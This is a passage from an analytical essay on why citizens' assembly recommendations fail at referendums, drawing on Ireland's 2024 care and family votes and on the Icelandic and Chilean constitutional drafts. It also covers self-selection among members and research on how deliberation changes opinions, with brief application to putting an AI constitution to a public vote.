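| Effect on carers and people who need care | – | 7% |
| Rights of disabled people | – | 5% |

Few people gave openly traditional reasons for voting No. Some of those who saw "no need for change" may have liked the old clause, but others probably thought it had no practical effect. In the same survey, 93% of No voters agreed that men should take as much responsibility as women for home and children. But about 35% of No voters thought family life suffers when a woman has a full-time job, compared with under 25% of Yes voters, so traditional views had some influence.

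The pattern by age is stronger evidence that attachment to the Ireland of 1937 did not defeat the amendments. If it had, the oldest voters should have opposed them most, but 35% of those aged 65 or over voted Yes to both, the highest share of any age group, compared with 23% of voters under 35.

Marriage mattered more to some opponents of the family amendment. In the phone survey reported in Coimisiún Toghcháin's *Care and Family Pre-Referendum Data Report 2024* (2024), 17% of those planning to vote No on family mentioned an attack on marriage. These voters were a substantial minority, but far too few to explain the margin by which the amendments lost.

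### Would the assembly's own care text have passed?

Some people voted No because they wanted the State to do more. Connolly describes feminists and disability activists who thought the new clause was still sexist, and also ableist, because it left care to families and did not mention disabled people's right to support in the community. The National Women's Council, however, backed both amendments as better than nothing. In *Poll*, Kenny (2024) reports a separate poll of 1,528 people in which "insufficient change" was among the complaints.

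Of the 331 people in the same pre-vote survey who planned to vote No on care, 14% said that the text did not go far enough, or that the government had watered it down or ignored the assembly, and 7% gave this as their main reason. The An Coimisiún Toghcháin exit survey found a similar group of voters who were willing to change the constitution but disliked the care clause. In that survey, 12% of voters said Yes to family and No to care, while only 3% did the reverse. Among supporters of the Social Democrats, a centre-left party, 31% voted Yes to family and No to care.

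There were probably too few of them to change the result. To win, a stronger care text would have needed about a third of No voters as well as everyone who voted Yes. If the 14% had switched, the Yes vote would have risen from 26% to about 36%. A more generous estimate from the exit survey counts every No voter who worried about the State's responsibility, carers or disabled people. They made up about 20% of No voters, and their switching would have raised the Yes vote to 41%.

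Both estimates are rough. Some people who complained about vague wording might have welcomed a firm duty, but some Yes voters might have worried about what it would cost. On this evidence, the assembly's text would have done better than the government's but still lost. The family result supports this, because that amendment kept more of what the assembly had wanted and did only six points better than the care amendment.

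### Did voters lack information and time?

The government published the amendments 13 weeks before the vote, with Christmas and New Year in between. The electoral commission, An Coimisiún Toghcháin, recommends at least 16 weeks, and it was still delivering its information booklet three days before polling day. The commission has an interest in recommending more time because it runs the information campaign, but there is independent evidence that many people were unsure until very late. In a poll after the referendums, 43% of those who voted said they had made up their minds on the family amendment within three days of polling day, and 46% said the same of the care amendment.

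The commission's polls before the vote also show a sharp late swing. Their Yes and No figures include people who were only leaning one way.

| Interviews held | Family: Yes | Family: No | Care: Yes | Care: No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23–29 February | 48% | 31% | 47% | 32% |
| 1–4 March | 51% | 32% | 47% | 31% |
| 5–7 March | 41% | 43% | 34% | 48% |

The last group had only 371 people, and each row covers different respondents, so part of the change may be chance. But the direction fits the result and how uncertain people explained themselves. One woman told An Coimisiún Toghcháin's interviewers that she had followed both sides on radio and television, that the Yes side had not convinced her, and that she would vote No if she was still undecided on the day. Voting No lets a voter in that position keep the existing text, whose effects she knows.

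In its official report, An Coimisiún Toghcháin seems to have counted some people twice when measuring objections to the wording. It reports that 38% of No voters on family gave the vagueness of "durable relationships" as their main reason and 32% found the wording confusing. For care, the figure for unclear wording is 24%. But in the phone survey before the vote, 25% of those planning to vote No on family mentioned "durable relationships" as one of their reasons and 13% gave it as the main one, which adds up to 38%. The other two figures are also sums of this kind (20 and 12, 15 and 9). The exit survey, with 27% and 12% for wording in general, is safer to use.

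More time would have helped people who had not read anything, but 62% of voters in the exit survey had received and read the booklet. They could not learn from it who would count as being in a durable relationship, or what would change in tax, inheritance and immigration law. The government had not proposed a legal definition, and the commission's role did not allow it to guess how courts would apply the phrase. Three more weeks of campaigning would not have settled these questions.

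The committee's family text would have raised the same question, since "not limited to the marital family" does not define which other families count. A published plan for legislation would probably have helped more than better wording or a longer campaign.

Voters' opinion of the government also mattered more than their stated reasons suggest. On the care amendment, 62% of Yes voters thought the government had done a good job, compared with 29% of No voters. Leo Varadkar, then prime minister, conceded that his government had struggled to convince people that the referendums were needed. People who don't see the purpose of a change, and have little trust in those proposing it, may well say they object to the wording.

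Trust in the assembly might have made up for this, but knowing that it existed was clearly not enough. In the exit survey, 47% of voters knew that there had been an assembly on gender equality, including 60% of Yes voters on care and 42% of No voters. As in British Columbia, people who knew about the assembly were more likely to vote Yes. But these figures imply that only about two fifths of them voted Yes on care, or about a third after correcting for the missing No voters. And anyone who knew exactly what the assembly had recommended on care had a good reason to vote No.

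### Did the 2018 assembly persuade voters on abortion?

Glennon attributes the success of the abortion referendum to several conditions that were missing in 2024. The public already wanted a more liberal law. The assembly worked out a detailed legal framework, the parliamentary committee broadly endorsed it, and the government promised to legislate along those lines if the amendment passed, so voters could compare a near-total ban with a specific alternative. Voters had no such comparison in the care and family referendums, and existing law did not clearly stop the government from helping carers or unmarried families.

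Votes inside and outside the 2018 assembly may have been similar because voters moved towards the assembly's view, or because its members already resembled the public. The second explanation is simpler, because it does not require voters to have heard of the assembly or trusted it. Only experiments can properly distinguish between the two, and researchers have run some in Ireland.

Other referendums make it less likely that persuasion was the main cause. In 2019 Irish voters relaxed the rules on divorce by a larger majority than they had given to abortion or same-sex marriage, though no assembly had recommended the change. Connolly argues that social change in Ireland has long come before constitutional change, because people were already living in ways the constitution did not recognise. On that view, the votes on marriage and abortion confirmed a change that had mostly happened. Voters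 also rejected the proposal on the president's age, which shows that the convention could not create support for a proposal few people cared about.

The assembly may have had more influence on politicians than on voters. David Farrell, who led research on both the convention and the 2016–18 assembly, pointed out on politicalreform.ie in 2018 that Ireland was the first country where national deliberative bodies had led to policy through referendums. A commenter on his article suggested that the assemblies merely gave cover to politicians who wanted referendums that the conservative wing of the main governing party would have resisted.

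The comment is conjecture, but if it is right, the assembly mattered more than the comment was meant to suggest. If politicians needed cover, the vote might have come later without the assembly, or on a narrower proposal. The most likely explanation of the 2018 result is that most voters had already come to favour a liberal law, and the assembly helped persuade politicians to offer them one.

### What should happen to a recommendation before the public votes?

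Turning an assembly's recommendation into law requires some changes in wording, so a rule against all changes would be unworkable. When the committee changed "wider community" to care outside the home and family, it kept the duty that members had asked for and explained the new wording. The government changed what members had decided when it replaced "take reasonable measures" with "strive".

A proposal can still pass after the government alters it. Most members of the convention had wanted to replace the ban on blasphemy with a provision on incitement to religious hatred. The government proposed only to remove the ban, and voters agreed by almost two to one. This proposal passed where the 2024 amendments failed because voters could see what it would do.

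The main damage from altering an assembly's conclusion is that the vote becomes less informative. Voters can no longer take the fact that people like them studied the question as a reason to support the government's text, even if the campaign still mentions the assembly. After a defeat, it is also hard to tell whether voters rejected the assembly's conclusion or the government's changes. Supporters of assemblies can blame the changes, while critics can point to an assembly whose members voted 98.9% for something the country did not want.

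Catherine Day, who chaired the Citizens' Assembly, had anticipated part of this problem. In its report, she accepted that parliament did not have to follow the recommendations, but asked for a clear explanation of any it rejected. Members had worried that their work would "gather dust on a shelf".

Farrell's review on politicalreform.ie shows that governments had been selective before. By July 2018, eight of the convention's ten topics had seen at least some progress. The government had rejected outright the recommendations on economic, social and cultural rights, and it favoured simply removing the "woman in the home" clause. Together with the care text of 2023, this suggests that Irish governments accept changes to personal freedoms more readily than duties that could cost the State money. Three cases are not many, but a future assembly that recommends a costly duty should expect resistance.

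Since 2024, people have debated when to use assemblies as much as how to treat their results. Glennon wants more attention to whether the public already agrees that change is needed and can see what it would mean in practice. She also notes that the abortion proposals came from deliberation on one specific topic, while the gender equality assembly had a very wide remit and produced 45 recommendations.

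Her second condition is easier to meet than the first. Polls had Yes ahead in both referendums until a few days before the vote, so a government looking for an existing consensus could have believed it had one. Waiting for agreement also has a drawback. If assemblies succeed only where most people already want change, they are of little use on questions where the public is divided or has not thought much, which is where informed advice should help most.

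Connolly would have let people vote on deleting the old clause separately from any new clause on care. She admits that nobody can be sure how that vote would have gone, but it would have given the public a clearer choice, though 84.3% of the assembly had voted against simply deleting the clause. Mary Lou McDonald, leader of Sinn Féin, then in opposition, said after the defeat that a government led by her party would return to the clause but not put the same questions again.

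As an easy safeguard, a government could ask the assembly's members to vote on the final wording and publish the result before the campaign. Voters would then know whether the assembly still supported the proposal, and a government that had weakened it would have to explain why. The Joint Committee on Gender Equality asked assembly members for their views on its draft options before it settled on a text.

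## What happened when assemblies drafted whole constitutions in Iceland and Chile?

Irish voters decided on one or two changes at a time. Iceland and Chile each tried to replace the entire constitution and asked voters about a long text that covered many questions, as an AI constitution does. Icelanders backed their draft in 2012, but parliament never enacted it. Chileans rejected a draft from a mostly left-wing body in 2022 and one from a mostly right-wing body in 2023.

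Neither country is a clean test of a citizens' assembly, because the drafters in both had stood for election. Only Iceland chose anyone by lot, and those people met for a single day and drafted no articles. Chile also made voting compulsory in both of its referendums on a draft, so many people voted who would normally have stayed at home. The two cases are better evidence of how people judge a long text than of whether they trust people chosen by lottery.

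### Iceland: approved by voters, dropped by parliament

The collapse of Iceland's banks in 2008 led to demands for a new constitution. On 6 November 2010, about 950 people met as a National Forum to discuss the values it should express. The organisers had selected them at random, according to the University of Iceland's *Sources on the constitution*. Later that month, voters chose 25 people from 522 candidates to write the text. Turnout was only 36%. The Supreme Court then annulled the election over faults such as numbered ballot papers, which might have let someone trace a vote. Parliament got around the ruling by passing a resolution that offered the winners seats on an appointed Constitutional Council, and all but one accepted. The council's own *The Constitutional Council* (2011) records that the resolution passed by 30 votes to 21, in a parliament of 63.

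The *Rules of procedure of the constitutional council* (2011) committed members to seek consensus "rather than force of vote". The public sent about 3,600 comments and 370 suggestions through the council's website. In July 2011, less than four months after they started, the members unanimously approved a draft of 114 articles.

The referendum of 20 October 2012 was advisory and had six questions. One asked whether the draft should be the basis of a new constitution, and the other five were about particular provisions. The percentages for those five come from the vote counts in the Icelandic Ministry of the Interior's *Advertisement of the results of the referendum on 20 October 2012* (2012).

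| Question | Yes |
|---|---|
| Use the council's draft as the basis of a new constitution | 67% |
| Make natural resources that nobody owns privately national property | 83% |
| Let voters choose individual candidates more than at present | 78% |
| Let a set share of the electorate demand a referendum | 73% |
| Give votes equal weight in all parts of the country | 66% |
| Include a provision on a national church | 57% |

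Voters backed a church provision that the council had not recommended. If the ballot had asked only one question, people who wanted both the draft and the church provision could not have voted for both.

Statistics Iceland (2013) put turnout at 48.9%, so fewer than a third of registered voters had voted for the draft. Politicians who disliked it could cite that low support. Under the existing constitution, parliament makes the final decision on an amendment and must pass it twice, with an election in between. The draft "failed to pass in the Althing in 2013", and later governments have not enacted it.

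 The quoted phrase comes from the Constitute Project's *Iceland's Draft Constitution of 2011* (2011), an online edition of the text.

The draft needed the votes of politicians whose power it would have limited. It would have changed how they won their seats and stopped ministers from holding the same post for more than eight years. Self-interest is a plausible reason for the failure, though it isn't proven. The council's unanimity did not help, because voters had elected its members as individuals who could not speak for the parties in parliament.

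### Chile's first draft

Chile's process began in October 2019 with mass protests over a rise in underground fares. The next month, the main parties agreed on a timetable for replacing the constitution, which dated from the dictatorship (Titelman, 2022, *¿Por qué ganó el rechazo a la nueva Constitución chilena?*). In October 2020, 78% voted for a new constitution and 79% chose a fully elected convention to write it.

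Chile's convention had 155 members, and each article needed two thirds of them, or 104 votes. A rule like this forces the majority to compromise only if the minority holds more than a third of the seats. The right-wing coalition held fewer, so left-wing parties and independents could pass articles without it. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Melendez write in *Rethinking the Role of Issue-Voting in Referenda* that some members who cared about a single issue pushed it as far as they could.

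Their draft declared Chile a plurinational state, meaning one made up of several nations, including indigenous ones. It provided for indigenous justice systems, abolished the Senate, and added a right to abortion and many social rights. On 4 September 2022, 61.9% of voters rejected it. *Chile's Constitutional Reform Process Rebooted* (2022) reports that every region voted against it and only 8 of 346 municipalities voted for it. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Melendez cite a count in which about 96% of referendums on replacing a constitution ended in approval.

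Many of the people who rejected the text had not helped to choose its authors. Turnout was about 43% when Chileans elected the convention and 86% when they voted on its draft, according to Unholster's *Tsunami Electoral*. In a survey from just before the referendum, reported in Panel Ciudadano UDD's *Los 5 millones de votantes* (2023), habitual voters favoured the draft by 51% to 49%, while people who voted only because they had to opposed it by 78% to 22%. The convention may have represented the people who elected it fairly well without representing the country. A lottery with quotas might have brought in a few more reluctant voters, but only if they accepted the invitation.

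### Why did Chileans reject it?

The think tank CEP (2023) interviewed 1,441 people face to face in November and December 2022. Those who had voted Reject could pick two reasons from a list.

| Reason for voting Reject | Share who picked it |
|---|---|
| How the convention's members worked | 32.6% |
| It would divide Chileans | 26.1% |
| It would hurt the economy | 20.1% |
| The organisation of the state | 16.3% |
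| Chile does not need a new constitution | 15.1% |
| The plurinational state | 13.9% |
| Social rights | 13.1% |
| President Boric's government | 11.3% |
| Women's rights | 5.3% |
| The ecological approach | 1.1% |

As in Ireland, the survey missed many people on the winning side. Only 47% of respondents who had voted said they voted Reject, about 15 points below the actual result, and the Reject voters it missed may have had different reasons.

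Distrust of the convention comes first on this list, but the order depends on how interviewers ask. Mascareño, Rozas and colleagues (2023), in *Apruebo y rechazo en septiembre 2022*, analysed the answers people in the same survey gave in their own words. The most common answer was that they had not liked the proposal, and complaints about the convention's members came second. Some of those who feared division were also objecting to a specific part of the text, since people said in these answers that plurinationality would divide the country.

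It is harder to say how much false beliefs mattered. Ayuso and Arce (2022), in *El rechazo aboca a Chile a un proceso constituyente incierto*, list messages that spread on social media. Some were factual claims, such as that the new constitution would eliminate pension funds and leave private property unprotected, and others were opinions, such as that plurinationality would divide Chile. Mapuche Nation, a site that supports indigenous rights, describes interviews by the journalism centre CIPER with 120 people in working-class areas of Santiago, some of whom had been influenced by distortions of this kind. That sample is too small and too local to give a national figure. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Melendez found that people who reported seeing fake news were more likely to support the draft, but these reports probably reflect whether people recognised fake news, or were ready to call something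 fake, rather than whether they believed it.

An experiment with 1,204 people in August 2022 gives better evidence that the campaign could hurt the draft. Good Authority, a political science site, reports that describing the draft as extreme and divisive increased opposition, while describing it as reasonable and based on consensus did not increase support. The experiment tested framing rather than false claims, so it can't show how many votes the false claims changed.

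Few people named the government as the reason for their vote, but opinions of it were closely related to how people voted. Among those who approved of Gabriel Boric, the left-wing president, 73% voted for the draft and 11% against. Among those who disapproved, 14% voted for it and 56% against. In Gonzalez-Ocantos and Melendez's models of voting intentions, a one-unit rise in support for the government went with a 56% increase in the probability of voting Approve, while a shift of one standard deviation to the left went with a 5% increase. These two changes are not the same size, so the gap looks larger than it is. Left-wing Chileans also had reason to like both Boric and the draft. Still, Boric had tied his programme to the result, and voting Reject was an easy way to oppose him.

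### The second draft lost too

Dislike of Boric was probably not the whole explanation, because voters also rejected a draft written by his opponents. In May 2023 Chileans elected a new council, and right-wing parties won 34 of its 51 seats, enough to approve articles without the left. The council amended a text prepared by experts, and 55.8% of voters rejected the result on 17 December 2023.

Opinion had turned against this draft before it was finished. In a CEP survey that ended on 2 November, days before the council delivered its final text, 8% were in favour, 30% were against and 53% were undecided (Mascareño, 2023). Voters may have been tired of the subject after four years. But in both bodies, one political side could write the text without the other.

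### How a text can lose when most people accept every clause

Gonzalez-Ocantos and Melendez quote the political scientists Alemán and Navia, who think different groups disliked different parts of Chile's 2022 draft. Each group may have been a minority, but they "ultimately coalesced in opposition to the text". This is the bundling problem, in which voters get one vote on many questions and an objection to any one of them can be enough for a no.

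An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a constitution has ten articles, and for each article, 8% of voters object strongly enough to reject the whole text. Suppose also that the objections are independent, so that a voter who objects to one article is no more or less likely to object to another. The chance that a voter accepts all ten articles is then 0.92^10, or about 0.43. A drafting body that perfectly mirrored these voters would pass every article by 92% to 8%, but about 57% of voters would reject the constitution.

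Longer texts are more likely to be rejected because they can contain more deal-breakers. If each deal-breaker independently put off only 2% of voters, 35 of them would be enough to produce a majority against.

The result depends heavily on how much the objections overlap.

| Who objects to the ten articles | Share who reject the whole text |
|---|---|
| The same 8% object to all ten | 8% |
| The articles form five pairs, and the same 8% object to both articles in a pair | 34% |
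| Objections to each article are independent | 57% |
| Nobody objects to more than one article | 80% |

In the second row, objections to different pairs are independent, so the calculation is the same as before with five articles instead of ten. Real objections overlap a lot, because someone who dislikes one left-wing clause will often dislike the next. Few real objections are deal-breakers. A voter may accept one clause to get another, and a bundle can win even when most people mildly dislike each part, if enough of them badly want one thing in it.

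Chile's 2022 vote partly fits the bundling account. The most common objection to a specific part of the text was the organisation of the state, but the Reject voters who picked it made up only about 10% of all voters. The figures were about 9% for plurinationality and 8% for social rights. However, even if no one picked more than one of the five specific subjects in CEP's list, those subjects together would account for only half of the Reject vote. The rest must have come from broader worries, such as the economy, or from feelings about the convention and the government.

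Gonzalez-Ocantos and Melendez tested reactions to individual clauses during the campaign. They showed people four pairs of imaginary constitutions and asked them to choose one from each. The constitutions varied at random in how they defined the state, organised the legislature, funded pensions and balanced nature against property. People planning to vote Reject were mostly indifferent to these differences, though they preferred a unitary state to a plurinational one. Across the whole sample, publicly backed pensions made a constitution more popular.

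The authors take this as evidence against the view that voters rejected the draft because of its content. It is weaker evidence against the bundling explanation, because an average can hide a small group with a strong objection. In the invented example, any one article is a deal-breaker for about 14% of those who vote no. If these no voters had to choose between two texts that differed only in that article, and the other 86% split evenly, 43% would still pick the text that included it, which could easily look like indifference. The experiment also covered only four subjects from a very long draft.

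The second draft had popular parts as well. In a 2023 poll by the firm Cadem, reported by Mediabanco, 85% favoured guaranteed choice in health, education and pensions, and 80% favoured having fewer members in the lower house. Only 28% planned to vote for the draft, and 53% against it. People tend to agree with attractive proposals when a pollster lists them one by one, so these figures probably exaggerate how much more popular the parts were than the whole.

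### Would separate votes help?

Iceland's ballot was a partial remedy because it let voters support the draft while disagreeing with the council about the church, and it showed parliament which provisions were most popular. But a separate vote on each of 114 articles is impractical, and many articles depend on others. If Chileans had voted to abolish the Senate but rejected the regional chamber meant to replace it, they would have changed the legislature in a way that no drafter had proposed.

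A developer that put a whole AI constitution to a single public vote would also struggle to interpret the result, because people could vote yes despite opposing some clauses, or vote no without indicating which clauses they wanted changed. Before such a vote, it would help to ask a sample of the public which clauses, if any, would make them reject the entire text, and then check how much the groups objecting to different clauses overlap. Polls usually measure average approval of each clause, which can be high for every clause even if most people would reject the whole text.

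## Why do people who deliberate end up apart from the public?

An assembly can disagree with the public because of who joined it or because of what its members heard and discussed. *Less Accurate Than Tossing a Coin?* (Webb, 2025), a report for the British think tank Policy Exchange, compared assemblies with the popular votes that followed. The public rejected the assembly's recommendation in 58% of cases. The assembly was more progressive than the public in 88% of cases, and the average gap was 25 percentage points. Webb blames both the membership and the group dynamics, but comparing an assembly's final vote with a referendum result can't show how much each contributed, because the final vote reflects both.

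### Who accepts the invitation

Most people invited to an assembly decline, and some who accept never attend. *Mini publics lack of representativeness and legitimacy beliefs* gives figures for three assemblies.

| Assembly | Invited people who agreed to take part | Selected people who turned up |
|---|---|---|
| G1000, Belgium | 3% | 70% |
| British Columbia | 7% | 63% |
| Dutch Civic Forum | 8% | 52% |

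Graduates, older people and men are usually over-represented among those who attend. Ireland's 2016–18 assembly, for instance, had too many middle-class and highly educated members. Gaps of 5 to 20 percentage points between an assembly and the population are common, and outsiders who learn of them think less of the process.

A low acceptance rate is a problem when willingness to attend is correlated with opinion on the question, but not when the people who accept are typical of the public. Suppose the public is evenly split on a proposal, and the organisers invite 5,000 supporters and 5,000 opponents. If 9% of the supporters and 5% of the opponents accept, the pool contains 450 supporters and 250 opponents. The overall acceptance rate is 7%, the same as in British Columbia, but about 64% of the volunteers are supporters before any discussion. A random draw of 100 members from this pool would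 almost certainly produce a majority in favour.

Quotas for age or gender correct this only as far as age or gender predicts opinion. If supporters are keener to attend in every age group and region, an assembly can match the census and still be 64% in favour. Adding more quotas soon becomes impractical, because two genders, four age bands, five regions and three levels of education make 120 combinations, more than many assemblies have seats. Even a random group of 100 people from an evenly split public could easily have anywhere from 40 to 60 supporters by chance.

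Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020) propose a partial remedy in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*. Their algorithm estimates how likely each volunteer was to accept, using data on the volunteers and public survey data on the population. It then gives volunteers from reluctant groups a better chance in the draw. In the invented example, an opponent who volunteers should get 1.8 times a supporter's chance (9% divided by 5%), which would restore the even split. But the organisers would have to know those two acceptance rates. If their data don't include opinions on the proposal, the algorithm may correct for education or age but miss the difference between supporters and opponents, which matters most.

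### Separating the volunteers from the process

Researchers have been able to measure the two causes separately in an Austrian assembly. In 2024 the heiress and activist Marlene Engelhorn set up the Good Council, whose 50 members met over six weekends to discuss the distribution of wealth and decide how to spend €25 million. The organisers invited 10,000 randomly chosen residents. Roughly 14% volunteered, perhaps because the council paid members €1,200 a weekend and provided childcare and interpreters.

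Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues (2025), in *The Good Council*, surveyed the members, a sample of the wider public, and volunteers who had not won a seat. Comparing the unsuccessful volunteers with the public shows the effect of self-selection, and comparing them with the members shows the effect of taking part. The differences below are on a scale from 0 to 1, and they don't add up exactly because each comes from a separate statistical model.

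| Outcome | Effect of self-selection | Effect of taking part | Members compared with the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for wealth and inheritance taxes | +0.11 | 0.00 | +0.14 |
| Knowing how much wealth the richest 1% own | +0.05 | +0.31 | +0.35 |
| Agreeing with one's own group's most popular tax design | +0.11 | +0.41 | +0.54 |

Most of the gap in support for these taxes existed before the first meeting. The final group closely matched the population on 35 social and attitudinal categories, but it was still skewed towards supporters of the taxes. The meetings had little room to raise support, because it already averaged 0.93 among volunteers who were not selected. A council founded by a campaigner against inequality probably attracts more supporters of wealth taxes than a government's assembly would, so the skew may be smaller elsewhere.

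Taking part had a much larger effect on members' views on the details. They had mostly agreed on the principle beforehand. After the meetings, 87% favoured a wealth tax that exempted the first €1 million, and 77% favoured the same exemption for inheritances.

Self-selection can't explain the most lopsided votes in other assemblies either. Ontario's members recommended a new electoral system by 94 to 8, and 36.9% of voters supported it. If the members had arrived with these opinions, and the people invited had been split like the voters, supporters would have had to join at about 20 times the rate of opponents. That is implausible, especially since few people can have had a firm view beforehand. Most members must have formed their opinion during the process.

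### How far do opinions move, and for how long?

Deliberative polls provide the most data on opinion change. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues combined 21 of these polls, with 5,736 participants. On a scale from 0 to 1, individual answers moved by 0.203 on average. Many of these moves cancelled out, but a group's average opinion still moved by 0.092.

America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in Dallas in September 2019, brought together 523 registered voters for a long weekend. A control group of 844 answered the same questions but did not attend. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) identified 26 proposals on which large numbers of Democrats and Republicans had started at opposite extremes. By the end, the two parties had moved closer together on 20 of them. Some shifts were as large as 40 percentage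 points, among Republicans on the harshest immigration proposals and among Democrats on the most ambitious plans for redistribution. The control group hardly moved, so news events are unlikely to explain the shifts.

In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) followed up with the participants ten months later. The table shows the participants' average positions on the polarised proposals, on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

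| Issue | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |

Most of the shift in participants' policy views had disappeared, except on health. Once the researchers allowed for changes in the control group, they found no clear lasting effect on those views. The weekend did seem to affect behaviour, since participants voted differently from the control group a year later. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to greater political engagement.

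They also argue that a deliberative poll serves its purpose even though participants return to their old opinions. The poll is meant to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh, and afterwards memories fade and people go back to their usual friends and news. This is a reasonable defence of the poll as a source of advice, but it is less convincing if somebody presents the result as the public's settled judgement, because the participants did not settle on it. The return to old opinions should also worry any government that plans to hold a referendum months after an assembly reports.

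The Austrian results lasted better. Eight months after the Good Council ended, its members still knew more than the unsuccessful volunteers and still agreed more closely on tax design, although only 56% of members answered that survey. Perhaps this is because the Austrians had agreed on a detail few of them had thought about before, while the Americans went home to an election campaign where the parties were contesting the questions they had discussed.

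### Information, discussion and pressure to agree

A weekend of deliberation includes reading, listening to experts, talking to strangers and thinking. Researchers have tried to find out which of these changes minds.

The clearest comparison of information with deliberation comes from Tanzania, which had recently discovered large gas reserves. *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2020) surveyed about 2,000 adults, showed a random subset a half-hour video about the options, and invited some of these viewers to a two-day deliberative event in Dar es Salaam. The video alone slightly improved people's knowledge of the gas discovery but had no significant effect on their opinions. The video and the event together moved three opinions by about 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move somebody from the middle of the population to about the 62nd percentile.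 Participants became more supportive of selling gas abroad and of spending the revenue on social services, and less supportive of handing out cash.

Participants in the event could also question experts, so they received more information than the people who only saw the video. The experiment shows that a short video is not enough, but it can't show that conversation among citizens made the difference. An earlier experiment in New Haven gives stronger evidence that conversation matters. According to J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, the discussions, rather than the invitation or the briefing materials, caused most of the change in opinion on revenue sharing. They had less effect on opinions about an airport expansion, which residents had already heard a lot about.

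Some of the benefit of deliberation could come from thinking hard about an issue, even alone. In *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) describe an earlier study of a citizens' jury in which attitudes changed most before the formal deliberation began, though that study had no control group. In their own experiment, they recruited several hundred constituents of two US senators to consider immigration reform. Some discussed it in online groups, others watched the same videos and worked through the same trade-offs alone, and a third group could look at the material or skip it. Thinking alone was better than just having access to the material, and group discussion had almost double the overall effect of thinking alone. But this overall effect combines outcomes such as satisfaction, knowledge and whether people felt they had changed their minds,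 so it doesn't measure how far their policy views moved.

This evidence suggests that discussion has an effect beyond that of information alone, and that the effect is largest when the subject is unfamiliar. Participants also seem to respond to the quality of the arguments they hear. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links opinion change after deliberation to people selectively adopting well-reasoned arguments, though this link doesn't prove that the arguments caused the change.

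Hearing from people whom a decision would affect could have a large effect on members, but none of these experiments isolates it. A member who listens to a carer describe her week may then give less weight to the cost of supporting carers, an effect that a briefing paper would not have had. Testimony usually comes together with expert evidence and discussion, so its separate effect is unknown.

One possible explanation is that participants feel pressure to agree. If they mainly wanted approval, opinions within each small group should converge. Groups should also move further towards the side they already favoured, and towards the views of their male, richer or better-educated members. Luskin and colleagues looked for all three patterns in 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue. Opinions within a group converged in 59.5% of cases, usually by very little. Groups became more extreme in 45.4%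 of cases, and moved towards the initial views of their advantaged members in 44.7% to 48.5%, depending on the kind of advantage. Social pressure should have pushed all of these figures well above half.

Fishkin, a co-author, invented the deliberative poll and has an interest in its reputation. The result also can't simply be applied to citizens' assemblies, because a deliberative poll asks for no joint decision, discourages shows of hands and collects opinions in confidential questionnaires. Luskin and colleagues expect more conformity when a group has to reach a consensus or vote in public, as many assemblies do.

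Under the Good Council's rules, a serious objection stopped the discussion until members had resolved it, unless the objector agreed just to have it recorded. This protected a lone dissenter, but she had to hold up 49 other people to use it. Politeness in the room can't fully explain the agreement on tax design, though, because members gave similar answers in an online survey afterwards and still agreed unusually closely eight months later.

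### Why the change doesn't reach outsiders

People outside an assembly hear its conclusion without the experience that led to it. Members of Ontario's assembly had months to weigh the objection to having more politicians against the benefits of their plan. A voter who first heard that objection during the campaign might well have found it decisive.

Participants also form relationships that the public doesn't share. In Dallas, they stayed in the same group of about 13 people all weekend and got to know one another. Someone who has spent three days with a likeable person from the other party may listen differently to that person's reasons than people at home, who see only a stranger they disagree with.

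Sandefur and colleagues also surveyed people who lived in the same villages and city blocks as the participants, and found no sign that participants had influenced their neighbours. After France's climate convention, Giraudet and colleagues (2022) found consensus among the members but no significant support for their approach among the broader public. Printed arguments may not change many opinions either. The University of Turku's *Citizens’ Jury Statement Increased Readers’ Knowledge of the Issue* describes a Finnish experiment in which reading a jury's statement taught people facts without changing their attitudes.

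This is less surprising given that people who attended the whole Dallas event drifted back towards their old opinions within ten months. A summary of the event is therefore unlikely to change the minds of people who stayed at home.

### Do the organisers produce the agreement?

Critics blame the gap on organisers, who they say choose the experts and the question to get the consensus they want. CAST's *Using citizens assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), a briefing from a British climate research centre, accepts that organisers and sponsors may influence an assembly through its topic, questions and discussion format. A writer in The Spectator, a conservative magazine, complains that the UK's climate assembly was asked how the country should reach net zero emissions by 2050, but not whether the target was sensible.

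In *Justification, Critique and Deliberative Legitimacy*, Böker objects more generally that organisers design assemblies like "recipes" for a particular outcome, such as informing citizens or breaking a deadlock. She argues that legitimacy depends on citizens challenging authority on their own initiative, which organisers cannot design into an event. An assembly may therefore be fair and well run and still leave the authority that commissioned it free from serious criticism.

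The French convention is a useful case because researchers observed it closely. Giraudet and colleagues found that the bodies steering it, above all the governance committee, significantly influenced how members framed the issues, but concluded that members kept their agency, creativity and freedom of choice. The paper discloses that one of the researchers had sat on the governance committee, so readers may want independent confirmation of that conclusion.

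Evidence from deliberative polls is more reassuring. In Tanzania, politicians from all three major parties helped to approve the script of the video. The researchers assigned facilitators to groups at random and found that participants did not move towards their facilitator's views. Participants also didn't adopt all the advice of economists, who traditionally recommend saving most of the revenue from a gas discovery. They favoured spending it before the event and still did afterwards. In Dallas, participants moved to the left on four issues and to the right on the economy, which doesn't look like the result of a consistent political bias among the organisers.

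But none of these studies tested the criticism directly by giving similar groups different experts or different questions. The search for social pressure by Luskin and colleagues doesn't test it either, because groups that all read the same slanted briefing can move in the same direction without converging any more than usual or following their richer members. British Columbia's and Ontario's assemblies chose different electoral systems, but this is only a hint that organisers' decisions matter.

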